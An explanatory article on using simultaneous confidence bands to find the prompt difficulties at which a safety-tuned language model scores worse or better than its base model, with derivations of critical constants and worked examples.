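# Simultaneous confidence bands for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model across difficulty or scale

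## Comparing two models along a curve

A simultaneous confidence band is a pair of curves, one above and one below an estimated curve, that enclose the whole true curve with a stated probability, such as 95%. Holbrook Working and Harold Hotelling derived one for a fitted straight line in 1929, and statisticians have since extended the method to many other kinds of curve. A developer who trains a language model to be safer can use such a band to judge on which prompts the model got worse, better or more prone to refuse, and how certain those conclusions are.

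The comparison is between two versions of one model. The base model is the checkpoint, or saved version, from which a round of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) started. It may already have learned to follow instructions. The safety-tuned model is the base model after fine-tuning meant to make it refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

### Why one average is not enough

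Most evaluators report a single accuracy figure per model and call the higher one better, as Chandrahas (2026) observes in *evalci*, a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations. A single figure can conceal two opposite changes. The numbers in this table are constructed, with 200 prompts in each group:

| Difficulty of prompts | Base model correct | Safety-tuned model correct | Difference |
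|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 160 (80%) | 176 (88%) | +8 points |
| Fairly easy | 140 (70%) | 144 (72%) | +2 points |
| Fairly hard | 100 (50%) | 96 (48%) | −2 points |
| Hard | 60 (30%) | 44 (22%) | −8 points |
| All 800 prompts | 460 (57.5%) | 460 (57.5%) | 0 |

After the training, a user who relies on the model for hard problems gets about a quarter fewer correct answers, but anyone who saw only the last row would conclude that accuracy had not changed.

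This kind of cancellation happens in practice, though the best-documented cases come from other kinds of fine-tuning. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the test items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net change of +0.05 percentage points. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, had earlier proposed counting both kinds of switch item by item.

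Counting switches does not show a developer where the model got worse. If losses and gains balance at every difficulty, accuracy has not changed at any difficulty, however many individual answers changed. To find out where the model got worse, an evaluator has to relate the changes to a measured property of the prompts.

### The difference curve

Both models answer the same prompts. A grader scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not; in a study of refusals, 1 means a refusal. Each prompt has a covariate, the quantity on the horizontal axis. The covariate is usually difficulty, but it can also be the time a person needs for the task. For comparisons across scale, it can be the number of answers sampled or the size of the model.

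The paired difference is the safety-tuned model's score minus the base model's score on the same prompt. It equals −1 if only the base model answered correctly, +1 if only the safety-tuned model did, and 0 if their scores are equal. The difference curve d(x) is the expected paired difference among prompts with covariate value x. In the table, the best estimate of d at "hard" is −0.08.

The word "expected" refers to an average over a population of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The true curve is defined over that population, and the benchmark gives a noisy estimate of it.

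Pairing makes the comparison less noisy. Two models tend to score low on the same questions, so much of the random variation from the benchmark's choice of questions cancels in the subtraction. In an illustrative calculation by Miller, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, pairing cuts the variance by a third. The reduction can be much larger when one model is derived from the other. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses the same 100 questions per language to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and its paired standard errors are between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

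### Searching the curve for differences

A pointwise interval is a confidence interval whose error rate holds at one covariate value chosen in advance. Suppose that in the hard group of the table, 30 answers went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The net loss is 16 in 200, or 8 points, and the standard error of the paired difference is about 3.3 points. The half-width of the interval is the standard error times a critical constant, which is 1.96 for a pointwise 95% interval, so the interval runs from −14.4 to −1.6 points. An evaluator who had planned from the start to look only at hard prompts could fairly report a loss.

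Liu, Jamshidian and colleagues (2005) warn in *Some New Methods for the Comparison of Two Linear Regression Models* that a pointwise interval supports an inference at only one covariate value, which the analyst must select before seeing the data. Most evaluators instead plot the whole range, notice where the models seem to differ, and report that part.

Suppose that safety training changed nothing at any difficulty, and that an evaluator computes 20 independent 95% intervals for the difference between the two models along the range. Each interval contains zero with probability 0.95, so all 20 contain zero with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 64%. The probability of making at least one false claim among all the claims made is called the family-wise error rate. With 100 independent intervals, it reaches 99.4%.

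The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% among the comparisons. For the four groups in the table, it raises the critical constant from 1.96 to about 2.50. The interval for hard prompts becomes −16.2 to +0.2 points, which includes zero, so the apparent loss is no longer significant. Corrections have a similar effect on published rankings. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs of models.

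The 64% figure assumes that the intervals err independently. That is reasonable for the four groups in the table, which contain different prompts, but not for points along a fitted curve, because the same prompts contribute to the estimate at every point. If the estimate is too low at one difficulty, it will almost certainly be too low at the next. A fitted straight line has only a height and a slope. With a large sample, the probability that its pointwise 95% intervals miss the true value anywhere along the line is only about 15%, however far the line extends.

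Correcting for every point therefore makes the band wider than necessary. Bonferroni's critical constant is 3.48 for 100 points and keeps growing as the plot gets finer, while a 95% band for the entire line needs a constant of about 2.45, however fine the plot is. More flexible curves can be wrong in more ways, so their bands need larger constants, but these are often still smaller than Bonferroni's. *Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2017) studies the sup-t band, whose critical constant is the simulated or bootstrapped quantile of the largest standardized error along the curve. The sup-t band was about 35% narrower than the Bonferroni band for the response of economic output to a monetary shock, and 15% narrower for a regression coefficient estimated under different sets of control variables.

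### What a 95% band guarantees

Let L(x) and U(x) be the lower and upper limits at covariate value x. Pointwise intervals satisfy L(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ U(x) with probability 95% at each x taken separately. For a simultaneous band, 95% is the probability that these inequalities hold at every x in the range at once.

The certified region is the set of covariate values at which the band for the difference curve excludes zero. The evaluator claims that the safety-tuned model scores lower where the band's upper limit is below zero, and higher where its lower limit is above zero.

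Ren, Telschow and Schwartzman (2022) prove that such claims are sound in *Inverse set estimation and inversion of simultaneous confidence intervals*. If the band encloses the true curve, then the true curve is below zero wherever the band's upper limit is below zero. The same reasoning applies to gains. A claim read off the band can therefore be false only if the band fails to enclose the true curve somewhere, which happens at most 5% of the time. The proof does not depend on how the evaluator came to notice a particular stretch of the curve.

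The result also covers every threshold at once. After looking at the plot, an evaluator can check where the loss exceeds 2 points, and then where it exceeds 5, without raising the error rate. Ren and colleagues describe this as protection against "data peeking". The protection covers only searches within one band. The error rate rises again if someone draws separate 95% bands for ten benchmarks, or tries several measures of difficulty and keeps the one with the most striking result.

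The 95% also describes how the method performs over many uses, not the probability that a given claim is true. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* (Meyer, 2026) shows the difference with an example from factory testing. Of 1,000 batches of tablets, 980 are sound. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 49 of the sound batches and 16 of the 20 defective ones, so 49 of the 65 alarms are false even though the test performs as specified. Similarly, if most rounds of safety training did no harm at any difficulty, a large share of the certified losses across many such rounds could be false.

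The guarantee does not cover some conclusions. A certified loss on hard prompts does not show that difficulty caused the loss, since the hard prompts may also be the long ones, or the ones about chemistry. It also does not show that the safety examples were responsible if the developer changed the system prompt or the answer format at the same time. The result applies to prompts drawn from the same stock, in Miller's sense, as those in the benchmark, and an evaluator needs other data to draw conclusions about other prompts. Where the band contains zero, the evidence is too weak to say which model is better at that difficulty, but this does not show that the two are equal.

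A band that excludes zero also does not show that a difference is large enough to matter. With enough prompts, a band can exclude zero when the loss is only a tenth of a point. To address this, the band can be compared with a meaningful threshold instead of zero. *SCoRES* (Yu, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2025) presents software that does this. In one of its examples, on how the eye's pupils react to light after cannabis use, the band shows that the difference between users and non-users reliably exceeds a chosen threshold from about 1.5 seconds after the light. In another, on blood pressure in pregnancy, the fitted line crosses the clinical threshold, but the band does not establish any region where the true line is beyond it.

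### Three assumptions

The guarantee holds only if the statistical model used to build the band is correct, and the classical band makes three assumptions that language-model evaluations may not satisfy.

Fitting a straight line to the difference curve assumes that the difference changes at a constant rate. Accuracy lies between 0% and 100%, so the difference shrinks at both ends when both models answer nearly all the easiest prompts correctly and nearly all the hardest ones wrongly. A line fitted to the resulting hump-shaped curve can be badly wrong across the range, and a band centered on that line has the same error.

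The noise must also have the same variance at every covariate value. For 0/1 scores, the variance of the paired difference at x equals the share of prompts at x on which the models' scores differ, minus d(x)². That share is unlikely to stay constant from the easiest prompts to the hardest.

The classical band treats the prompts as independent, but many benchmarks contain clusters of prompts with correlated results, such as several questions about one passage.

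### Precedents and current practice

Using a simultaneous band to compare a safety-tuned model with its base is a proposal that no published evaluation appears to have tried. Work on language models still relies mostly on pointwise intervals. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of how models' reasoning turns out when its length is limited, draws 95% bands around its curves and states that they do not have simultaneous coverage. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* gives each before-and-after comparison its own 1.96-standard-error interval.

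The nearest precedent in language-model evaluation is probably *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), which puts a simultaneous band around the differences between English and many other languages. However, its horizontal axis is an unordered list of languages, so there is no curve to fit. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shares the aim of certification. Its methods "certify" groups of people for whom a model performs adequately and "flag" those for whom it does not, with statistical guarantees over many groups.

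The closest example in form comes from weather forecasting. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, compare temperature forecasts for Europe from an AI model with those from a conventional physics-based system, at 31 lead times six hours apart. Their 90% band shows that the AI forecasts are better up to about 100 hours ahead. Beyond 150 hours, the physics-based system is more accurate. Lead time here corresponds to difficulty for a safety-tuned model, and the sign of the difference changes along it, as in the constructed table.

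## How the band is built, from a comparison of women's and men's blood pressure

The classical band compares two straight lines. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with textbook data on systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) and age. They fit one line for women and another for men to find the ages at which women have the lower average pressure. In a comparison of language models, the safety-tuned model would replace the women, the base model would replace the men, and difficulty would replace age. The errors in the two blood pressure lines are independent because the women and men are different people. Comparing two models on the same prompts instead requires fitting a single line to the paired differences.

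### The model and the fitted difference

The model assumes that a woman of age x has a blood pressure of a_W + b_W·x + e, and a man of the same age a_M + b_M·x + e. The error e stands for everything about a person other than sex and age. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and has the same variance, σ², in both groups and at every age. The true difference between the lines is itself a straight line:

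d(x) = (a_W − a_M) + (b_W − b_M)·x

The method of least squares estimates the four coefficients, and subtracting one fitted line from the other gives the estimated difference, d̂(x). Its variance is σ²s²(x), where

s²(x) = 1/n_W + (x − x̄_W)²/S_W + 1/n_M + (x − x̄_M)²/S_M

Here n is the number of people in a group, x̄ is their mean age, and S is the sum of the squared distances of their ages from that mean. The 1/n terms come from uncertainty about the height of each line. The other two terms come from uncertainty about the slopes, which matters more at ages further from the mean.

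The analyst does not know σ and has to estimate it. The estimate σ̂ is the square root of the sum of the squared residuals from both lines divided by n_W + n_M − 4. The 4 is there because the two lines use up four coefficients. The divisor is the number of degrees of freedom, ν. It is 65 in this example, which has 40 men and 29 women. The band is then

d̂(x) ± c·σ̂·s(x)

with the same critical constant c at every age.

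The band's width varies with the standard error σ̂s(x). *Minimum area confidence set optimality for confidence bands in simple linear regression* (Liu and Hayter, 2007) reports figures for the 40 men alone, who were between 18 and 70 years old, with a mean age of 46.92. Their fitted line rises by 0.961 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) per year of age, and σ̂ is 8.479. From these figures, the standard error of the men's line is 1.3 mmHg at the mean age, 3.0 at age 18 and 2.5 at age 70. A 95% band for ages 18 to 70 has c = 2.514, so it extends 3.4 mmHg either side of the line at the mean age and 7.4 at age 18. Statisticians call this band hyperbolic because its edges form a hyperbola.

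### Deriving the critical constant

The band encloses the true difference everywhere if the standardized error, |d̂(x) − d(x)| / (σ̂s(x)), is at most c at every x. Finding c therefore requires the distribution of the largest standardized error along the line. The errors at all of the infinitely many values of x come from just two random quantities.

Let x₀ be the age at which s(x) is smallest. For a single line this is the mean age, and for a difference it lies between the means of the two groups. At x₀, the error in the estimated difference is uncorrelated with the error in the estimated difference in slope. If these two errors have standard deviations σh and σg, then s²(x) = h² + g²(x − x₀)², and the error at any age is

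d̂(x) − d(x) = σ·[h·Z₁ + g·(x − x₀)·Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables.

Dividing by σs(x) turns the right-hand side into w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂, with w₁ = h/s(x) and w₂ = g(x − x₀)/s(x). Since w₁² + w₂² = 1, (w₁, w₂) is a vector of length 1 whose direction depends on x. (Z₁, Z₂) is a vector with a random direction and a random length, R = √(Z₁² + Z₂²).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that |w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂| is at most the product of the two arrows' lengths, which is R. It equals R when the arrows point in the same or opposite directions. The first arrow turns through half a circle as x runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so at some x it lines up with the random arrow, whichever way the random arrow points. The largest error on the whole line, in units of σs(x), is therefore exactly R.

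Replacing σ with its estimate divides R by σ̂/σ. R² has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Independently of it, σ̂²/σ² is a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom divided by ν. Half the square of the largest standardized error therefore follows an F distribution with 2 and ν degrees of freedom, and

c = √(2F)

where F is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α, the permitted error rate. For a straight line the F value has a closed form, so no table is necessary:

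c = √(ν·(α^(−2/ν) − 1))

With α = 0.01 and ν = 65, this gives c = 3.146. As the sample grows, c approaches √(−2 ln α), which is 3.03 for a 99% band and 2.45 for a 95% band, as quoted earlier.

Liu, Lin and Piegorsch (2006), in *Construction of exact simultaneous confidence bands for a simple linear regression model*, credit Working and Hotelling with the band for a known σ. Henry Scheffé extended it in 1953 to an unknown σ and to several covariates. With p covariates, the constant is √((p+1)F), where F has p+1 and ν degrees of freedom. Scheffé's method is better known for comparing group averages. In that setting, it covers infinitely many contrasts with a joint confidence of exactly 1 − α, according to *Scheffe's method*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency.

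The Cauchy-Schwarz step makes the band wider than necessary unless the model is a straight line and the range of x is unlimited. Wynn and Bloomfield showed this in 1971, according to Lu and Kuriki (2015) in *Simultaneous confidence bands for contrasts between several nonlinear regression curves*. When either condition fails, the first arrow does not point in every direction, so the largest error is often smaller than R. The gap is large in an example from *Confidence sets for a level set in linear regression* (Wan, Liu and Bretz, 2022), which fits a fourth-degree polynomial to 35 observations of infant mortality and birth weight. The Scheffé constant for five coefficients would be about 3.56, but the exact constant over the observed range of weights is only 2.99.

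### The link with the partial F test

The usual textbook method for comparing two regression lines is the partial F test, whose null hypothesis is that the lines have the same intercept and slope. The analyst fits one common line to everybody, then separate lines for women and men, and measures how much the separate lines reduce the sum of squared residuals. The test statistic is half of that reduction divided by σ̂². The test rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds the F value in the formula for c.

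Liu and colleagues prove that this test rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the band excludes zero at some x, because the test statistic equals half the square of the largest value of |d̂(x)| / (σ̂s(x)) on the whole line. For the blood pressure data the P-value is below 0.00001, so at some point on the line the estimated difference is more than five standard errors from zero. Unlike the P-value, the 99% band shows at which ages the sexes differ and by how many mmHg. It lies entirely below zero from age 21.3 to age 47, where the plot ends.

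The test can also reject the null hypothesis because the band excludes zero at impossible ages. Suppose that everyone in a study is between 18 and 70, and that ν is again 65. The estimated difference is 1 mmHg at age 45, with a standard error of 2, and it falls by 0.468 mmHg per year, with a standard error of 0.15. The errors in these two estimates are independent. The partial F test rejects the null hypothesis at the 1% level (P = 0.0096). But the band excludes zero only between the ages of about −160 and −7, so it includes zero at every age in the study.

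The same thing can happen on a difficulty scale, where a fitted line extends past the easiest and hardest prompts to difficulties that no prompt has. An evaluator who reported only the significant test would claim a difference between the models that might not exist on any real prompt.

### Limiting the range

The whole-line band uses part of its permitted error on ages where the model is meaningless, so a band that has to hold only from age a to age b can be narrower. Over that range, the arrow (w₁, w₂) turns through an angle φ of less than half a circle. The cosine of φ is the correlation between the estimated differences at a and b. When the two estimates are weakly correlated, the angle is large and the band can miss the true difference in more independent ways.

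If the random arrow or its opposite points into the fan that the first arrow sweeps out, the largest error is still R. If not, the largest error occurs at one end of the range. It equals R times the cosine of the smallest angle between the fan and the line along which the random arrow points. Averaging over all directions gives a formula that Liu, Lin and Piegorsch trace to Wynn and Bloomfield. With angles in radians, it is

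α = (φ/π)·(1 + c²/ν)^(−ν/2) + (2/π)·∫ (1 + c²/(ν·sin²t))^(−ν/2) dt

where the integral runs from t = φ/2 to t = π/2. The first term covers random arrows that point into the fan, and the second covers the rest. A computer can solve the equation for c by trial and error. When a and b coincide, φ is zero and c is the ordinary pointwise value from the t distribution. When the range is unlimited, φ is π and c is √(2F). Liu, Lin and Piegorsch wrote the formula for a single line, but it also holds for a difference between two lines if φ comes from the correlation between the estimated differences and ν is n_W + n_M − 4.

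For ages 17 to 47, the 99% constant in the blood pressure example is 2.969, about 6% below the unrestricted constant of 3.146. Using the smaller constant moves the start of the certified region from age 21.3 to 19.1. The pointwise constant is 2.654, but using it across the whole age range would raise the error rate from 1% to about 2.3%.

Liu and colleagues call 17 to 47 the observed range of ages, but Liu and Hayter's figures for the men in the same textbook go up to 70. The band is still valid, because an analyst may choose any age range as long as they do so without looking at the blood pressures. But the certified region ends at 47 because the band ends there, not because the difference between the sexes disappears.

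It also explains why the restriction helped as much as it did. The angle for the difference between women and men from 17 to 47 is about 67 degrees, judging by the constants that Liu and colleagues report. For the men's line over their full age range of 18 to 70, the estimates at the two ends have a correlation of −0.51, which corresponds to an angle of about 121 degrees. The fan already covers most of the half circle, so restricting the band to that range lowers the 95% constant only from 2.547 to 2.514. An evaluator should therefore expect a small gain from restricting the band to the difficulties in the benchmark, and a larger one only if the question concerns part of that range.

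With several covariates there is no such simple integral, and the analyst finds c by simulation. Jamshidian, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *SimReg*, describe software that does this:

1. Draw a random arrow from the normal distribution, with one component for each coefficient of the difference.
2. Find the covariate values in the permitted range at which the standardized error is largest. Geometrically, this means finding the smallest angle between the random arrow, or its opposite, and the directions that the range allows.
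3. Multiply the length of the random arrow by the cosine of that angle, and divide by a random draw of σ̂/σ.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th or 99th percentile of the results as c.

Liu and colleagues used a million repetitions to obtain 2.969, with a standard error of 0.003.

The range need not be a single interval. *Exact one-sided simultaneous confidence bands via Uusipaikka's method* (Pan, Piegorsch and West, 2003) gives the example of soil pollution along a line that crosses bodies of water, where only the stretches on land matter. Esa Uusipaikka's 1983 method finds the exact constant for such separate intervals. A benchmark that combines primary-school and university questions, with nothing in between, would need the same method.

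### One-sided bands

Someone who wants to know only whether women have lower blood pressure than men needs only an upper limit for the difference. The band can then fail in one direction instead of two, so a smaller constant is enough. Liu, Lin and Piegorsch give a formula for this case that involves no integral. It simplifies to

α = P(t > c) + (φ/2π)·(1 + c²/ν)^(−ν/2)

where t follows a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The first term is the error rate of a one-sided pointwise limit, and the second is the price of covering a whole range, which grows in proportion to the angle. For ages 17 to 47 the solution is c = 2.711. At that value the pointwise term contributes about 0.4 percentage points of the permitted 1%, and the range contributes the other 0.6.

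| 99% band for the difference | Critical constant | Ages at which women's average is certified lower |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, all ages | 3.146 | 21.3 to 47 |
| Two-sided, ages 17 to 47 | 2.969 | 19.1 to 47 |
| One-sided, ages 17 to 47 | 2.711 | 17 to 47 |

The one-sided band shows that women's pressure is lower than men's across the whole age range, but it can never show that women's pressure is higher at any age. Likewise, an evaluator who uses a one-sided band to look for losses after safety training cannot report a gain. To claim that there was no loss, the evaluator also needs a margin. The evaluator must also choose the direction before looking at the data, because picking the side that seems significant afterward doubles the error rate.

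In some applications the choice of side is obvious. Pan and colleagues analyse data on 12 pregnant women in the Faroe Islands, whose diet included pilot whale meat contaminated with mercury. Health officials worry only about high concentrations, so an upper limit is enough. The 95% constant for intakes from 0 to 675 micrograms a day is 2.43, against 2.86 for a two-sided band over the whole line. At an intake of 650 micrograms, the upper limit on the average concentration in umbilical cord blood is 3.124 micromoles per litre.

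In a second example from Liu and colleagues, the conclusion depends on which band is used. They compare the oxygen consumption of 31 people, divided into faster and slower runners, with age and pulse as covariates. Over all ages and pulses, neither the two-sided 99% band, with a constant of 3.745, nor the one-sided band, with a constant of 3.583, shows a significant difference. When they restrict the one-sided band to ages 38 to 45 and pulses of 160 to 186, the constant falls to 3.125, and the faster runners show significantly higher consumption in a small area around age 45 and a pulse of 175. Liu and colleagues stress that the 99% guarantee holds only if the choice of limits did not depend on the measured responses. Readers of a published analysis usually cannot check this, so an evaluator who plans to use a restricted or one-sided band should register the range and direction before running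 the models.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided band also affects how exact the certified region's error rate is. Wan and colleagues prove that a one-sided band produces a region with an error rate of exactly α in the least favourable case. For a two-sided band, the error rate is at most α and may be lower, because the band can miss the true curve where it is far from the threshold without making any conclusion false. A two-sided band has the advantage of dividing the range into three parts. In the birth-weight example, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the mortality rate is above 1% for infants weighing up to 2.42 kg and below 1% for those above 2.84 kg. Between those weights, the data are inconclusive.

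### Other shapes

A band can have straight edges instead of hyperbolic ones. A three-segment band starts from confidence intervals at the two ends of the range and joins their limits with straight lines. If the two intervals are equally wide, the band has constant width. A two-segment band starts from limits on the line's slope and its height at the mean of x, and widens in straight lines on both sides of that mean.

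To compare the shapes, Liu and Hayter take all the straight lines that fit inside each band and measure the area that their pairs of intercept and slope cover. Every such line could plausibly be the true one, so a band with a smaller area is more informative. They reject the more common criterion, average width, because over an unlimited range it can favour a two-segment band that is extremely wide in the middle of the data.

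By their criterion, the Working-Hotelling band is the best possible over the whole line. Over a limited range, the best three-segment band is sometimes better than the hyperbolic band, but by at most about 2% in their calculations. When the range is very wide compared with the spread of the data, the three-segment band can be about 20 times worse. For the 40 men, it includes 19% more candidate lines than the hyperbolic band.

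A band's total area doesn't show where the band is narrow or wide. At age 18, the best three-segment band for the men extends 6.8 mmHg either side of the fitted line, compared with 7.4 for the hyperbolic band. But at the mean age it extends 6.2 mmHg, compared with 3.4. An evaluator who cared only about the easiest and hardest prompts might reasonably prefer the three-segment band.

Convenience used to be another reason to choose a different shape. *Easy-to-construct confidence bands for comparing two simple linear regression lines* (Hayter, Liu and Wynn, 2007) concentrates on bands whose constants come from standard distributions, so that an analyst can look them up. A computer can now solve the equation for the restricted hyperbolic band almost instantly, so there is little reason to choose a band that is wider in the middle, where most benchmarks have most of their prompts.

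## A worked example with 1,000 prompts and unequal variance

The formula for the blood pressure band adds the variances of the two lines, which is wrong when a base model and its safety-tuned version answer the same prompts. If a prompt is confusingly worded, both models tend to fail on it, and both fitted lines are too low near that difficulty.

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer runs both models on 1,000 prompts, with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 10. This is a realistic benchmark size. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions about the noise, about 969 questions are enough to detect an average difference of 3 points 80% of the time.

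### Subtract first, then fit

Suppose each model's scores vary around that model's own line with a variance of 0.20. The variance of the difference between the two models' scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the scores have a correlation of 0.6, the covariance is 0.12 and the variance of the difference is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. The two-group formula leaves out the covariance and gives 0.40, which would make the band about 58% too wide.

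Real benchmarks show a similar loss of precision. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. In the median case, an unpaired calculation required 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired one.

The developer can fix this by fitting one line to the 1,000 paired differences. Both models answered prompts of the same difficulties, so this gives the same line as fitting each model separately and subtracting, but with a different standard error. The residuals of the new line already reflect the correlation between the models, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it. The line has two coefficients, which leaves 998 degrees of freedom.

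### Where the band certifies a loss

Let the fitted line be

d̂(x) = 0.03 − 0.015x

with a residual standard deviation of 0.40. The safety-tuned model appears to be 3 points better on the easiest prompts and 12 points worse on the hardest, and the line crosses zero at x = 2. The mean difficulty is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to about 8,333, so the standard error is

0.40 × √(1/1000 + (x − 5)²/8333)

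The standard error of the fitted line is 0.0126 at x = 5 and 0.0253 at either end. With 998 degrees of freedom, the critical constant for a 95% band over the whole line is c = 2.451. The band therefore extends 3.1 points either side of the line at x = 5 and 6.2 points at the ends.

The upper limit falls below zero at x = 4.15, and the band shows a loss at every difficulty above that. At x = 10 the loss is between 5.8 and 18.2 points. Pointwise intervals, with a constant of 1.96, would put the start of the loss at 3.79. Limiting the band to difficulties from 0 to 10 lowers the constant to about 2.42 and moves the start only to 4.13.

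The fitted line is positive on easy prompts, but the band there includes zero. At x = 0, the band runs from −3.2 to +9.2 points. Its lower limit is above zero only for x < −6.5, where there are no prompts. The developer can report a loss on harder prompts, but cannot say that training improved the model on easy ones.

Current studies would more often divide the prompts into groups. Chandrahas's software library *evalci* offers paired tests for this purpose, with corrections for multiple comparisons. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their base models on legal exams in Bangladesh, using the same 100 questions for both. It applies McNemar's test, which compares how many questions only the fine-tuned model answered correctly with how many only the base model did. It then uses the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's, to control the family-wise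 error rate across 36 combinations of model size, language, exam year and retrieval condition.

If the developer split the 1,000 prompts into ten groups of 100, each group's average would have a standard error of about 4 points. After correction for ten tests, a group would need a difference of about 11 points to be significant. The expected loss in the hardest group is 11.25 points, so even that result would be borderline. The regression can detect smaller losses because every prompt contributes to the estimate at every difficulty. That advantage depends on the assumption that the difference follows a straight line.

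### Why the variance changes with difficulty

So far the calculation has used a residual standard deviation of 0.40 at every difficulty, which is unlikely to be right for 0/1 scores. The square of a paired difference is 1 when the two scores differ and 0 when they match. Its average at difficulty x is therefore the disagreement rate q(x), the share of prompts on which exactly one of the models is correct. Since a variance is the average square minus the squared average,

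v(x) = q(x) − d(x)²

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same expression from the two models' win rates. The variance is constant only if q(x) and d(x)² change by the same amount.

Whether disagreement rises or falls with difficulty depends partly on the answer format. Four-option multiple-choice questions produce a lot of disagreement when they are too hard for both models. Harmon gives a formula for the number of changed answers that guessing alone would produce. For two models that guess independently among four options, it implies that 37.5% of the results differ, even though neither model is better. When models have to write out an answer, guessing rarely works, so both fail on nearly all of the hardest prompts and disagreement falls toward zero.

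Disagreement is uneven even without retraining. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran one small model repeatedly while switching on software features that speed up its responses and should not affect its answers. Each feature changed the graded result on at most 0.41% of questions from MMLU, but on 4.5% to 6.5% of problems from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems that need long derivations. About 70% of the changes were in the tenth of items where the model had the least clear preference between its two most likely next words. Fine-tuning changes a model far more than these features do, so the rates do not carry over, but an evaluator should expect the same kind of unevenness.

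### What the common formula gets wrong

Suppose that disagreement in the example rises in a straight line from 2% at x = 0 to 30% at x = 10:

q(x) = 0.02 + 0.028x

The average is 16%, which matches the residual standard deviation of 0.40, since 0.40² = 0.16. The term d(x)² is at most about 0.014, which is small enough to leave out at first.

The fitted value at any difficulty x₀ is a weighted sum of the 1,000 paired differences. Prompt i has the weight

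wᵢ = 1/1000 + (x₀ − 5)(xᵢ − 5)/8333

and the variance of the fitted value is the sum of wᵢ²·v(xᵢ) over all the prompts. At x₀ = 10, the weight simplifies to (1 + 0.6u)/1000, where u = xᵢ − 5. The hardest prompts have a weight of 0.004, and the easiest have a weight of −0.002. The prompts that matter most for the estimate at the hard end are therefore also the noisiest.

In terms of u, the disagreement rate is 0.16 + 0.028u. The variance at the hard end is then 1/1000 times the average of (1 + 0.6u)²(0.16 + 0.028u). Over an even spread of prompts, u and u³ average zero and u² averages 8.33, so

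variance = (0.64 + 0.28)/1000 = 0.00092

The square root, 0.0303, is the standard error at the hard end. At the easy end the weights are reversed and the second term changes sign, so the variance is (0.64 − 0.28)/1000 = 0.00036 and the standard error is 0.0190. The common formula gives 0.0253 at both ends because it contains only the first term. It is correct in the middle, where every prompt has the same weight. Including d(x)² slightly lowers the standard errors, to 0.0298 at the hard end and 0.0188 at the easy end.

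The assumed rates also limit the true difference. At x = 0, the models' scores differ on only 2% of prompts, so the true gain there is at most 2 points. At least a third of the fitted 3-point gain must therefore be estimation error, which is unsurprising with a standard error of almost 2 points.

With the disagreement rates above, a nominal 95% band misses the true line somewhere about 6% of the time, only slightly more than the intended 5%. But it misses the true value much more often at the hard end (4.1% of the time) than at the easy end (0.1%). With equal variance, it would miss 1.4% of the time at each end.

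This matters most for claims about the size of the loss. With the common formula, the band supports a claim that the loss exceeds 5 points at difficulties above 8.7. With the correct standard errors, the upper limit at x = 10 is −4.6 points instead of −5.8, and the band does not support that claim anywhere between 0 and 10. Around x = 4, the correct standard errors are smaller than the common formula's, so the band shows a loss starting at about 3.8 instead of 4.15. The pointwise intervals with the wrong standard errors also showed a loss starting near 3.8, but this is a coincidence.

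### Sandwich standard errors

In a real evaluation, the developer does not know v(x). The usual repair is to replace v(xᵢ) in the sum with the squared residual of prompt i:

estimated variance = Σ wᵢ²eᵢ²

One squared residual is a very poor estimate of the variance at that difficulty, but the errors largely average out over 1,000 prompts. Statisticians call the square root of this sum a heteroscedasticity-consistent standard error, or a sandwich standard error, because in matrix notation the squared residuals stand between two copies of the same matrix. Using this standard error doesn't change the fitted line.

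Long and Ervin (1998), in *Using Heteroscedasticity Consistent Standard Errors in the Linear Regression Model*, tested the method on simulated data with 25 to 1,000 observations. In one of their cases with unequal variance, the standard test's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 15%, instead of the intended 5%, as the sample grew. A larger benchmark does not solve the problem because the common formula stays wrong with any number of prompts.

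The basic sandwich formula tends to underestimate standard errors in small samples, because the line is fitted to the same data and the residuals are therefore a little smaller than the true errors. Long and Ervin recommend the HC3 version for samples of 250 or fewer. It divides each residual by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ measures how much observation i affects its own fitted value. In the 1,000-prompt example, hᵢ is at most 0.004, so HC3 raises the standard errors by less than half a percent. With 100 prompts, it would raise them by about 3% at the ends of the range.

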